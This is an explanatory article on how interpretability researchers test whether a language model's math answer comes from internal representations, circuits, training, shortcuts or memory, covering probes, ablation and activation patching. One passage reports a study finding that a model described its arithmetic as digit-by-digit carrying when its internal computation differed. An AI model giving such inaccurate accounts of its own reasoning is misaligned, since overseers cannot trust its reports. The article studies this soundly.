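# How to tell whether a language model's mathematical answer comes from an internal representation, a circuit, a training signal or a shortcut

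## What are the four explanations, and can they all be true of one answer?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Such models now solve mathematical problems ranging from school arithmetic to open research questions. Developers design the training but don't write the methods the models use, so researchers have to find out what the training produced. Some researchers, in a field called mechanistic interpretability, study the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer. Others change the wording of a problem or the course of the training and observe the effect on the answers. Both groups try to explain why a model got a problem right, and their explanations often seem to conflict when they don't.

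A very easy problem can illustrate all four explanations. Suppose we ask a model, "Sam has 5 apples and buys 3 more. How many apples does Sam have?" and it answers 8.

The model may hold the relevant quantities in a *representation*, a pattern in its internal activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes a text) that stands for a quantity or property. Here there would be one pattern for 5, another for 3 and perhaps one for "add". A *circuit* is a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers propose as the path that computes a given behaviour. In this case, some parts would fetch the two numbers and others would combine them. The *training signal* is the data, loss (a measure of error) or reward that shaped the model before anyone asked about Sam, such as the many sums in its training text. Or the answer may come from a *shortcut*, which relies on a cue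 or a remembered answer and fails when that doesn't match the mathematics. For example, a model that adds any two numbers it finds near the word "more" gets Sam's apples right. But it also answers 8 when Sam has 5 apples, 3 more than Ana, and the question is how many Ana has, which is 2.

### From the question to the answer

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or short strings of digits. It turns each token into a vector, a list of some thousands of numbers, which every layer reads from and adds to. The running vector at each token position is called the *residual stream*. Most current language models share this design, the transformer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two main parts.

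Attention heads move information between positions. For the position it is working on, a head gives each position up to that point a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and writes into the stream a mixture of what it finds there in those proportions. At the end of the apple problem, heads could in this way bring the 5 and the 3 together. MLP layers (the letters stand for multi-layer perceptron) work on one position at a time. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the vector and, the more strongly it responds, adds more of its own fixed vector to the stream. If *h* is the stream as it enters a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step,

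*h*′ = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

and *h*″ passes to the next layer. Because the components only ever add, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have written so far. Researchers can therefore credit a share of the answer to a particular part of the network. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and in this case 8 scores highest.

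Many models write out intermediate steps before answering, called a chain of thought. Each token a model writes becomes input for the next, so the text can serve as scratch paper. A model can also answer the apple problem without writing any steps, and it then computes the answer in a single pass through its layers.

Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, traced problems of this kind through Llama-3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. They used 3,600 simple problems of one or two steps. At the last token position, a signal for the operation (such as plus or minus) appeared around layers 13 and 14, and the numbers appeared around layers 15 and 16. The MLP at layer 18 contributed most to working out the result. The researchers then transplanted middle-layer activations from a problem stated in letters, whose answer was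 *x* − *y*, into the run for 5 + 3, and the model's preference changed from 8 to 2.

### Where the ability comes from

The weights are the numbers that determine what each head and neuron does, and they start out random. *Pretraining* adjusts them using a very large amount of text. The model predicts the next token, the loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and the training procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. *Fine-tuning* continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked solutions.

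Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or *RLVR*, doesn't require worked solutions. The model writes several attempts at a problem, an automatic check compares each final answer with the known one, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more probable. Because the check covers only the final answer, an attempt that reached 8 by adding gets the same reward as one that reached 8 by a rule that happened to work.

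### Four kinds of claim

The four explanations can all be true of one answer because they describe different things: what the model stores (internal representation), how it processes what it stores (circuit), how the ability arose (training signal) and which features of the problem the answer depends on (shortcut).

In 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen drew part of this distinction for animals. He separated the question of which mechanism produces a behaviour from the question of how the behaviour develops during the animal's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies the same questions to machines, and counts training data and architecture as part of development. Answering one question does not answer the other. Barez and colleagues make this point about methods that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training examples. These methods can show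 where a behaviour came from, but not the computation that now produces it.

Explanations of the trained model can be divided further using three questions that the vision scientist David Marr introduced for studying the brain: what problem a system solves, what algorithm it uses, and how its physical parts carry out that algorithm. A full circuit claim covers the last two. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a mechanistic explanation needs both the "what", an algorithm that tracks the internal computation, and the "where", its location in the network. A shortcut claim concerns the first question. It means that the model solves a slightly different problem from the one on the page, such as "add the numbers near *more*" instead of "work out how many apples Sam has".

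Researchers who mix these levels can disagree even when their findings are compatible. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) gives an example from networks that learn modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. Earlier analyses had found different circuits in different networks and disagreed about whether the networks shared a solution. The paper attributes much of the confusion to comparisons that ignored the level of description, and argues that the different circuits all carry out the same, more abstract algorithm.

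All four explanations can be true of one answer. Suppose a developer runs RLVR on a set of problems in which "more" always calls for addition. The reward strengthens a group of heads and neurons that respond to "more", fetch the two nearest numbers and add them. The model then answers 8 to the question about Sam. That answer involves representations of 5 and 3, a circuit that uses both, a training signal documented in the developer's records, and a shortcut. Of the four, only the shortcut implies the wrong answer about Ana.

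The tracing of Llama-3 8B leaves this possibility open. In some of Cheng and colleagues' pairs of problems, the numbers stay the same, but someone "buys" in one problem and "eats" in the other, which changes the correct operation. Because the verb and the operation change together, those pairs cannot show whether the model works out the situation or only reacts to the verb. The transplants are good evidence that the model uses an internal pattern for the operation, but they don't show what in the text triggers that pattern.

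A model can also have both a shortcut and a sound computation. *The Readout Shortcut* (2026) describes tests of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems. In one example, the researchers gave the model a correct worked solution to a problem whose answer was 72, then appended the sentence "Therefore, the answer is 45." The model answered 45. When they instead cut the solution off before its final step, leaving no finished answer to copy, the model produced 72. It could do the last step itself, but copying the final number masked this. Copying also requires internal machinery, because the model has to represent the 45 and carry it to the output.

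Two of the four explanations, a circuit and a training signal, apply loosely to every answer, because every answer comes from some computation and every trained weight has a history. They explain almost nothing until someone identifies the specific circuit or signal. Barez and colleagues distinguish research that looks for the components behind a whole capability, tested on a set of problems, from research that traces the computation behind one prompt. This distinction matters because a circuit found for this 8 may not be the model's circuit for addition.

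### The contrasts that experiments can test

Real conflict arises between two accounts of the same kind, and each of the four explanations has a contrast of its own.

To explain an answer by a representation, researchers need to distinguish information that the model *uses* from information that is merely *decodable*. They often look for a quantity with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to read a property from the activations. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but it may play no part in the answer. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this point. It cites earlier work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour depended on the property. To show that the model uses the information,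 a researcher has to change it and see whether the answer changes as expected.

The field's vocabulary makes this difference easy to miss. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish a narrow technical sense of "mechanistic", which requires a causal claim about what happens between input and output, from a broader sense that covers any description of a model's internals. Two papers can therefore both claim a mechanistic account of arithmetic when only one has tested whether the model uses what that paper describes.

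A circuit might carry out a *general procedure* or combine *partial rules*. Adding column by column and carrying is a general procedure because the same steps work for any pair of numbers. A partial rule does only part of the work. For 36 + 59, one rule might place the total somewhere from 90 to 99 and another might fix the last digit as 5, which together leave only 95. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, seems to do something similar. According to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), which describes work by Lindsey and colleagues, the model solved 36 + 59 partly with internal features that act like a lookup table ("add something near 36 to something near 60") and partly with features that calculate. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying, so its own explanation is poor evidence about its circuit.

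The same paper calls the lookup features "latent shortcuts". Under the definition used here, that label needs more evidence. Partial rules that together give the correct answer to every sum are just an unfamiliar way of adding, so the rules are a shortcut only if they get some sums wrong.

Disabling a component does not show whether the model uses a procedure or a set of rules either. If a researcher disables a neuron and the model gets sums wrong, the neuron mattered. Hu and colleagues call this causal relevance and distinguish it from causal role, the operation that the component performs. Removing a neuron that handles carrying would cause errors, and so would removing one that favours totals in the nineties. To tell the two neurons apart, a researcher has to predict which sums the model will get wrong and in what way.

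One possible shortcut is to remember an answer instead of computing it. If the training data contained the problem about Sam together with its solution, the model may reproduce the 8 from memory. Remembering also takes a circuit, so finding a circuit does not rule memory out. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments on small transformers that learned symbolic reasoning tasks from scratch, in which an early circuit that memorised gave way during training to one that generalised. The survey also covers shortcuts that involve no remembered answer. Some models treated the operations in an arithmetic problem as if their order never mattered. They succeeded on problems with a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

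A training signal can *teach* a model a new ability or *elicit* an existing one. Elicitation is training or prompting that makes a model more likely to use an ability it already has. Prompting is the clearest example because it changes no weights. In 2022, researchers found that asking a model to think step by step improved its answers to simple math problems. RLVR might only make that habit permanent, or it might build an ability the model lacked. The reward causes the improvement in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers have to test what the model could do before training, or train it with a reward that carries no information about correctness and see whether its score still rises.

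### Why a test score cannot decide

In 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* covered a public dispute over that question. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that to trust AI systems, people need them to get the right answer for the right reason. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University suggested that the models mostly retrieve and combine text that looks like reasoning. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI said that his company's model reasons as a human would, and that a well-known critical study from Apple reflected a training quirk in now-obsolete models.

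Nobody in that dispute denies that the models can get important results right, so more correct answers of the same sort would not end it. A benchmark is a finite list of problems, and the score is the share on which the model's output matches the key. Two models that give the same outputs get the same score, whatever goes on inside them. As Barez and colleagues note, one may rely on features that carry over to new problems and the other on a brittle cue. The score is computed from outputs, not activations, so it can't show whether the model uses a piece of information or whether that information is merely decodable. It also can't show that a model's rules are partial if they cover the problems on the list. Remembered answers get full credit, and Barez and colleagues cite a finding that even one copy of a benchmark in the pretraining text can inflate the result. A rise in score doesn't show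 whether training taught an ability or elicited one the model already had, because either would be expected to raise it.

Low scores are hard to interpret too. Cheng and colleagues split GSM8K problems into two steps, setting up an expression and calculating its value. In one problem, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. A model can fail to answer 10 because it sets up the wrong expression or because it miscalculates 12 × 50/60. The researchers therefore also asked models for the expression alone, for the expression with letters in place of numbers, and for the value of an expression already written out. Without a chain of thought, the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models they tested were much better at setting up expressions than at calculating. Letting four of the models write out their steps raised accuracy by an average of 62.8 percentage points on the original problems and 58.7 on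 pure calculation, but only 6.7 on setting up the expression in letters. Most of the apparent reasoning failures were therefore calculation errors, though the researchers acknowledge that leaked test data may account for part of the gain on the original problems.

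## What does each explanation predict when the model is probed or altered?

Two models can reach the same answers by different routes and get the same score, so researchers need tests whose results depend on the route. They can read or change the model's activations, change the problem, or change the training. For example, four hypothetical models might all answer 75 when asked, "Tom has 47 marbles and buys 28 more. How many does he have?"

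The *adding model* infers from the story that the marbles go into one pile, carries 47 and 28 through its layers and adds them by a procedure that works for any two numbers. The *rule model* chooses addition for the same reason but calculates with partial rules. One rule places the total in the seventies and another gives the last digit as 5. The *cue model* uses the shortcut from Sam's apple problem, adding any two numbers it finds near the word "more". The *memory model* was trained on this problem and its solution, and it reproduces the 75.

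Real models are probably mixtures of these cases. The cue model, for instance, still has to add somehow, and could use either a general procedure or partial rules. The pure cases are useful because their predictions are easy to work out.

### Reading an activation with a probe

To look for the first number in Tom's problem, a researcher runs the model on thousands of similar problems with different numbers. For each one the researcher saves the activation vector *h* at one layer and one position, for instance the last token. The model itself stays fixed. A *linear probe* is then a list of weights *w* and a constant *b*, chosen so that

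*ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b*

comes as close as possible to the first number in each problem. (The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) The researcher tests the probe on problems that played no part in the fitting. If *ŷ* comes out near 47 for Tom, the 47 is decodable at that layer and position.

This probe would succeed on the adding model and the cue model, since both need the 47 to add. On the rule model it might recover only the last digit and the rough size. It could easily succeed on the memory model too, because that model has to recognise the problem and the 47 is part of the text. A successful probe therefore rules out none of the four.

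It may not even show much about the model's representation. To train a probe, the researcher has to give it the right answers, and a flexible enough probe can learn to produce them from almost any activations that differ from word to word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which the word kept wherever it occurred, and trained a second probe to predict those labels. The labels are arbitrary, so the probe can learn them only by memorising which label goes with which word. They then defined

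selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

In the marbles example, the real task might be to read the last digit of the first number, so 47 and 57 are both labeled 7. In the control task, each number gets a random digit, perhaps 3 for every 47 and 8 for every 57. With invented accuracies of 94% on the real task and 61% on the control, selectivity is 94 − 61 = 33 percentage points.

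Hewitt and Liang used this control when they probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech such as noun and verb. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on the real task but 92.8% on the control, a selectivity of only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). A researcher who says that a number is represented in the layer where a probe scores highest should therefore check the control as well.

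Barez and colleagues say that when selectivity is low, researchers can't tell whether the probe relied on the property or on something else. Low selectivity therefore doesn't show that the property is absent. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that the control task is rather trivial, because its labels are random and a pure memoriser does as well on it as anything can. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the researchers replaced the trained model with a random one, so control accuracy depends partly on the representation, not only on the probe.

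If a probe has to identify the number itself, as one label out of a hundred, then shuffling which label goes with which number produces a task that is just as easy. Selectivity, the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the shuffled ones, will be near zero however well the model represents the numbers. To avoid this, the researcher has to probe for a property that several numbers share, such as the last digit, or test the probe on numbers it never saw in training.

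The other difficulty concerns totals. Suppose one list of weights *w*₁ reads 47 from the activations and another, *w*₂, reads 28. Then

(*w*₁ + *w*₂) · *h* = 75

and a linear probe can find the total in a model that has not yet added anything. Random labels won't expose this, because the control probe would fail and selectivity would look excellent.

A probe can also detect a related property instead of the one it is meant to find. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, give the example of a probe for grammatical category that actually detects word identity, since many words nearly always belong to one category. They also warn against ranking properties by probe accuracy. In a speech model, their probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but this doesn't show that the speaker matters more to the representation. They instead predict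 the activations from a list of properties and measure how much the prediction worsens when they leave one out. This handles overlapping properties better, but as they acknowledge, it still only observes the model. To find out whether the model uses a property, a researcher has to interfere with the model.

### Removing a component by ablation

In an ablation, the researcher overwrites one component's output while the model runs on a problem, then compares the new answer with the original. *Zero ablation* replaces the output with zeros, *mean ablation* with the component's average output over many texts, and *resample ablation* with its output on another text.

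Suppose a researcher ablates the components that bring 47 and 28 together and combine them. The adding model would no longer get 75, or its other sums, right. The cue model would also fail to get 75, and it would stop adding in problems where the word "more" had led it to add by mistake. Removing only one rule from the rule model should produce a recognisable error. Without the last-digit rule, for example, its answers should stay in the seventies but end in the wrong digit. The memory model should still answer 75, because it doesn't use these components to produce that answer.

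Such predictions assume that ablation takes something away and leaves the rest of the model working normally, and often it doesn't. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that zero has no special meaning for an activation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, turn this point into a measurement. Take a neuron and two problems that differ in one respect. Let *m* be the midpoint between its two activations, Δ the second activation minus the first, and *v* the value that the researcher writes in during a run on the first problem. The dose is

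λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its normal value. At λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes the two problems, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would take in the other problem.

In an invented example, a neuron has activation 6 when Tom buys marbles and 2 when he loses them, so *m* = 4 and Δ = −4. Setting the neuron to zero gives λ = 2(4 − 0)/(−4) = −2. The researcher meant to remove the information that Tom buys marbles, but the neuron now indicates a loss twice as strongly as it does when Tom loses them. Later layers may also receive a value that never occurs in ordinary use.

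Ablation also disturbs the rescaling step that transformers apply to the residual stream. Before scoring the possible next tokens, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing one component's output usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured this in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* for an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The enlargement occurred in 100% of cases under zero ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 90.66% under resample ablation. For another head in the same model, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's score even though the head had been supporting that token.

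Other components can also hide the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated attention layers in a language model with seven billion weights while it recalled facts, such as which sport a player was known for. When they removed one layer, a later one often contributed more. In the middle layers, such changes restored about 70% of the score that the correct token had lost. Rushing and Nanda found the same tendency in ordinary text and in several families of models. In their example, a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, so the rest of the model has made up 0.3. The amount of compensation varied greatly between texts, and sometimes the model overcompensated, so no standard correction exists.

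In the best-known case, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a drink to someone. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes three attention heads that help produce "Mary". The model normally scores the right name 2.57 above the wrong one. Removing the three heads changes that margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

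To find such backups, Gong and colleagues ablate each candidate head twice, first in the intact model and then after removing the main heads, and look for heads whose ablation has a larger effect the second time. This method scored 0.941 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best method that examined only the intact model scored 0.665.

Researchers disagree about what a backup is. Gong and colleagues describe a dormant component that becomes active when the main one fails. Ahmad and colleagues think nothing switches on. They studied four open models of seven to nine billion weights as the models judged statements true or false, and weakened the main signal by degrees instead of deleting it. Of the 81 later directions that the signal could reach, 68 responded roughly in proportion to the change. Most of those 68 already opposed the signal in the intact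 model, so their opposition weakened as the signal did. A straight line fitted to the other doses also predicted the responses at intermediate doses, which is hard to explain with a switch, though the researchers concede that another smooth curve might fit too.

On either account, a small loss after ablation is weak evidence that a component is unimportant. But none of these experiments used mathematical problems, so they don't show how often backup components compensate for an ablated one in arithmetic.

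### Swapping an activation by patching

Activation patching inserts an activation that the model itself produced on another text. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs. For the marbles:

1. In the *clean* run, the model reads Tom's problem with 47, and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the *corrupted* run, the model reads the same problem with 57 in place of 47, for which the answer is 85.
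3. In the *patched* run, the model reads the corrupted problem again, but the researcher overwrites one component's activation with the one from the clean run.

If the answer moves back towards 75, the component carries something about the difference between the two problems. The usual measure is the gap between the model's scores for the two answers. Writing *L* for the score of 75 minus the score of 85,

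normalised patching effect = (*L*(patched) − *L*(corrupted)) / (*L*(clean) − *L*(corrupted))

With invented scores of *L* = 6 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 3.5 in the patched run, the effect is (3.5 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.75. Patching this one component closed three quarters of the gap between the corrupted and clean scores. An effect of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean behaviour. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes that values outside this range are possible. A patched score of −5 would give −0.1, because the component pushed the model further towards 85.

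The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, inserting a corrupted activation into the clean run to see whether the 75 disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the right answer shows that a component is *sufficient*, given everything else in the corrupted run, while breaking that answer shows that the component is *necessary*, given everything else in the clean run.

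Suppose the clean problem is 47 + 28 and the corrupted problem is 57 + 36. Restoring only the activation that carries 47 won't bring back 75, because the model then adds 47 and 36. A researcher who only tries to restore the answer could conclude that this activation doesn't matter. Corrupting the activation for either number in the clean run does break the answer, which shows that both matter. The opposite happens if the model has a backup, so that either of two heads can deliver the 47 alone. Corrupting one head then leaves the answer at 75, while restoring one head is enough to bring 75 back if the corrupted problem changed only the 47.

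The choice of corrupted text matters as much as the direction. Changing 47 to 57 reveals components that track the first number, but not those that select addition, because addition is correct in both problems. To find those, a researcher has to keep the numbers and change the operation, as Cheng and colleagues did with "buys" and "eats".

Some researchers corrupt the text by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. Zhang and Nanda compared this with swapping in similar words. When GPT-2 XL recalled facts, the peak in the middle layers was two to five times as high with noise as with word swaps. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, word swaps gave the more concentrated effect. The two methods also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda recommend word swaps, and found tentative evidence that noise pushes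 the model outside its normal range. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for analysing models that score other models' answers, likewise uses a contrasting real text by default and uses zero ablation only when none is available.

### Predicting the exact result of a swap

In both of Nanda's papers, "interchange intervention" is another name for activation patching. The term is more useful if it refers only to a swap whose exact result a hypothesis predicts.

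Suppose a researcher hypothesizes that an activation in the middle layers holds the first number and that later layers add the second number to it. The researcher runs the model on "Tom has 57 marbles and buys 12 more", saves that activation, and inserts it while the model is adding 47 and 28. If the hypothesis is right, the model should add 57 and 28 instead and answer 85.

The other problem uses 12 so that each possible result has a different meaning. An answer of 85 indicates that the activation held the first number. An answer of 69, the other problem's total, suggests that it already held the finished total, and an unchanged 75 suggests that the model didn't use it for the number. If the other problem had been 57 and 28, its total would also have been 85, and the researcher couldn't have told whether the activation held the first number or the total. A single success could be luck, so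 the researcher repeats the swap with many pairs of problems and counts how often the predicted answer appears.

The adding model and the cue model should both answer 85, and so should the rule model if the swap changes every activation its rules use. If the researcher changes only the activations for the last digit, the answer won't change, because 47 and 57 both end in 7. This would not show that the model doesn't use the number. The memory model has no stored answer for 57 and 28, so it should keep answering 75 or produce something unrelated.

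A swap can also succeed trivially. Replacing the vector for 47 with the vector for 57 before the first layer is equivalent to changing the prompt to 57 + 28, so any model that can solve that problem will pass. The swap is informative only at a later layer or another position. Even there, the activation may carry information besides the number, and more than one mechanism could explain the success.

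Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, ran a related experiment on real arithmetic. They took pairs of short questions with the same operation but different numbers, moved the output of one attention or MLP layer from one run to the other, and measured how far the model's probabilities shifted between the two answers. They repeated this with pairs that have the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. A component that holds the numbers should matter in both cases, while one that holds the answer should matter much less when the answers are the same.

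In GPT-J, the MLPs at layers 19 and 20 had a large effect at the last token when the answers differed. When the answers agreed, the effect of the MLPs in that part of the model fell sharply. The effect of attention was strongest at layer 13 and followed much the same pattern across layers in both cases. This is good evidence that attention brings the numbers to the end of the question and that later MLPs produce the total. But the swaps weren't designed to produce a third answer such as Tom's 85, and they can't show whether the MLPs follow a general procedure or combine partial rules.

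### Changing the problem or the training

None of these swaps tests why the model adds. The cue model represents 47 and 28 as accurately as the adding model does, and it passes every test that changes only the numbers. A comparison problem distinguishes the two, as with Sam's and Ana's apples: "Tom has 47 marbles, 28 more than Ann. How many does Ann have?" The answer is 19, but the cue model gives 75. The adding and rule models should answer 19 if they can also subtract, which the researcher can check by asking for 47 − 28 directly. The memory model is harder to predict because it has no stored answer to this question, but it might also answer 75 if the wording is close enough to the original.

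Cutting the problem off after "Tom has 47 marbles and buys" tests for memory more directly. The shortened problem gives no number to add to 47, so a model that supplies the 28 or the 75 probably remembers the original. Neither test needs access to the activations, so researchers can use both on commercial models.

To test whether a training signal caused an ability, a researcher has to change the training and see whether the ability changes. Experiments on the finished model aren't enough. If two models had exactly the same weights, but one had learned to add in pretraining and the other through RLVR, every probe, ablation and swap would give the same result on both, because the weights and the input text determine all the activations.

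For Tom's problem, that means training two models in the same way, one with the problem in its data and one without. The researcher also has to remove reworded copies, or the memory model could learn the 75 from a problem about Tim's marbles. The other three models should still answer 75, since they can use what they learned from other problems. Removing one problem is too small a change to test the claim that training taught the cue model its shortcut. For that, the researcher would have to add problems in which "more" calls for subtraction.

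Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, show why such a claim has to specify the starting model. They used OLMo-2, an open model with seven billion weights whose developers published snapshots from different stages of training. Two of these snapshots both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic problems. After the same reinforcement learning with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

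In another experiment, the researchers trained two snapshots on the same written attempts with the same randomly assigned rewards. The later snapshot gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one 0.6. With a different set of attempts, the later snapshot gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. Only the starting weights differed, so the training signal alone can't explain the difference in gains.

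Watching an ability develop is weaker evidence of its cause than changing the training. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) followed two Pythia models through 19 snapshots and probed them for 12 properties of language, such as part of speech. It also measured how sensitive the loss was to changes along the directions the probes read. For 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger, this sensitivity first peaked before the probe improved fastest. Training may therefore start to shape a property before a probe can read it well. But the researchers didn't alter the training, so the order of events doesn't establish what caused the improvement.

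### The predictions side by side

| Test | Adding model | Rule model | Cue model | Memory model | What it separates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for 47 | Readable | Readable, perhaps only as last digit and rough size | Readable | Often readable | No pair reliably |
| Swap in the state for 57 | 85 | 85, if the swap reaches every rule | 85 | 75 or an unrelated answer | Memory from the other three |
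| Ablate the path that combines the numbers | Loses 75 and other sums | With one rule gone, errors that fit the remaining rules | Loses 75 and other "more" problems | Still 75 | Memory from the other three; adding from rule only by the pattern of errors |
| Ask how many Ann has | 19 | 19 | 75 | 75 or a guess | Cue from adding and from rule |
| Cut the problem off before "28" | No basis for 75 | No basis for 75 | No basis for 75 | May supply 28 or 75 | Memory from the other three |
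| Retrain without the problem | Still 75 | Still 75 | Still 75 | Loses 75 | Memory from the other three |

The adding and rule models are the hardest pair to separate because they differ only in how they calculate, but a finer swap could distinguish them. Suppose a researcher finds the activations that carry only the last digit of the first number in 47 + 28 and replaces them with those from a problem that begins with 41. A model that adds column by column now gets 1 + 8 = 9 in the last column, with nothing to carry, so it answers 69. In the rule model, the last-digit rule also gives 9, but the other rule depends on the number's rough size, which hasn't changed, and still places the total in the seventies. The rule model therefore answers 79, which is neither 47 + 28 nor 41 + 28.

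Even an answer of 79 would need checking, because a column-by-column model could also produce it. Such a model might use a second copy of the digit to decide whether to carry. If the researcher missed that copy, the model would still carry the 1 from 7 + 8 and answer 79.

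## When does a number readable inside the model carry its answer?

The adding model and the rule model both need the last digit of 47 in a form they can use separately from the number's size. There is good evidence that real language models represent numbers this way. But the pattern researchers first took as a sign of this representation also appears in a network from which no linear probe can read the last digit. Even when a probe can read a number well, that number may have no effect on the answer.

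### Waves and digits inside number representations

A token's *embedding* is its vector before the first layer. Taking the same entry from the embeddings of 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on gives a sequence of values, which a Fourier transform splits into waves of different periods. A strong wave of period 10 means that numbers ten apart, such as 7, 17 and 27, have similar values, so the wave can mark the last digit. A wave of period 2 separates even from odd numbers, and a wave with a period in the hundreds changes slowly and marks rough size. A *Fourier feature* is a component of a number's representation that repeats with a fixed period.

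In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) found strong waves with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL, an open model with 1.5 billion weights. They first fine-tuned the model on sums of two numbers up to 260, after which it solved 99.74% of unseen problems. They then converted the activations at each of its 48 layers into scores for the possible answers. Between layers 20 and 30, the leading answer was often within 10 of the correct one but rarely exact. For 15 + 93, some components raised the score of every number near 108, while others raised the score of every even number or of every number with the right last digit, so the correct answer was the number whose score they all raised.

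To test whether the model uses these waves, Zhou and colleagues filtered them out. Removing the slow waves from the MLP layers cut accuracy to 35.9%. The wrong answers were off by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, so the last digit was still right. Removing the fast waves from the attention layers cut accuracy to 78.4% and caused errors smaller than 6. These errors show that the slow waves help set the answer's approximate size and the fast waves help set its exact value. Removing slow waves from attention left accuracy at 99.1%, and removing fast waves from the MLPs left it at 98.1%.

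The waves came from pretraining. The same network reached only 94.4% accuracy when it was trained on addition alone, starting from random weights. It showed no such waves, and its answers were often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2 small, reached 54% from random weights. When it started with pretrained embeddings and all its other weights were random, it reached 100% in all five runs.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, started from the mistakes models make. When the correct total is 833, a model is more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 834. When Llama 3 8B added between four and eight numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had only one wrong digit. If a model stored each number as a point on a line, its wrong answers should be close to the correct total.

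They therefore trained a separate probe for each digit, which maps the activation to a point on a circle with ten positions. The digit *d* belongs at

(cos(2π*d*/10), sin(2π*d*/10))

so 9 and 0 are neighbours, as 12 and 1 are on a clock. On numbers that the probes had never seen, they read every digit correctly 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, another open model. The same method in bases other than ten typically managed no more than 20%, although base 5 did better. Treating the whole number as one position on a circle of 2,000 worked less than 1% of the time.

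Levy and Geva then edited the digits. They gave Llama 3 8B prompts such as "375 + 0 =" and, at layer 3, reversed the part of the activation that one digit's probe reads. This moves the digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds or subtracts 5, so editing the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave exactly the predicted number in 15% of edits to the hundreds digit, 10% to the tens and 15% to the units. Inserting a random number would succeed 0.1% of the time, so the model does use these circles. But the edits succeeded far less often than the probes did at reading the digits. Levy and Geva suggest that the model may hold the number in other forms too, or may have passed some of the information on before layer 3.

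### A wave does not guarantee a readable digit

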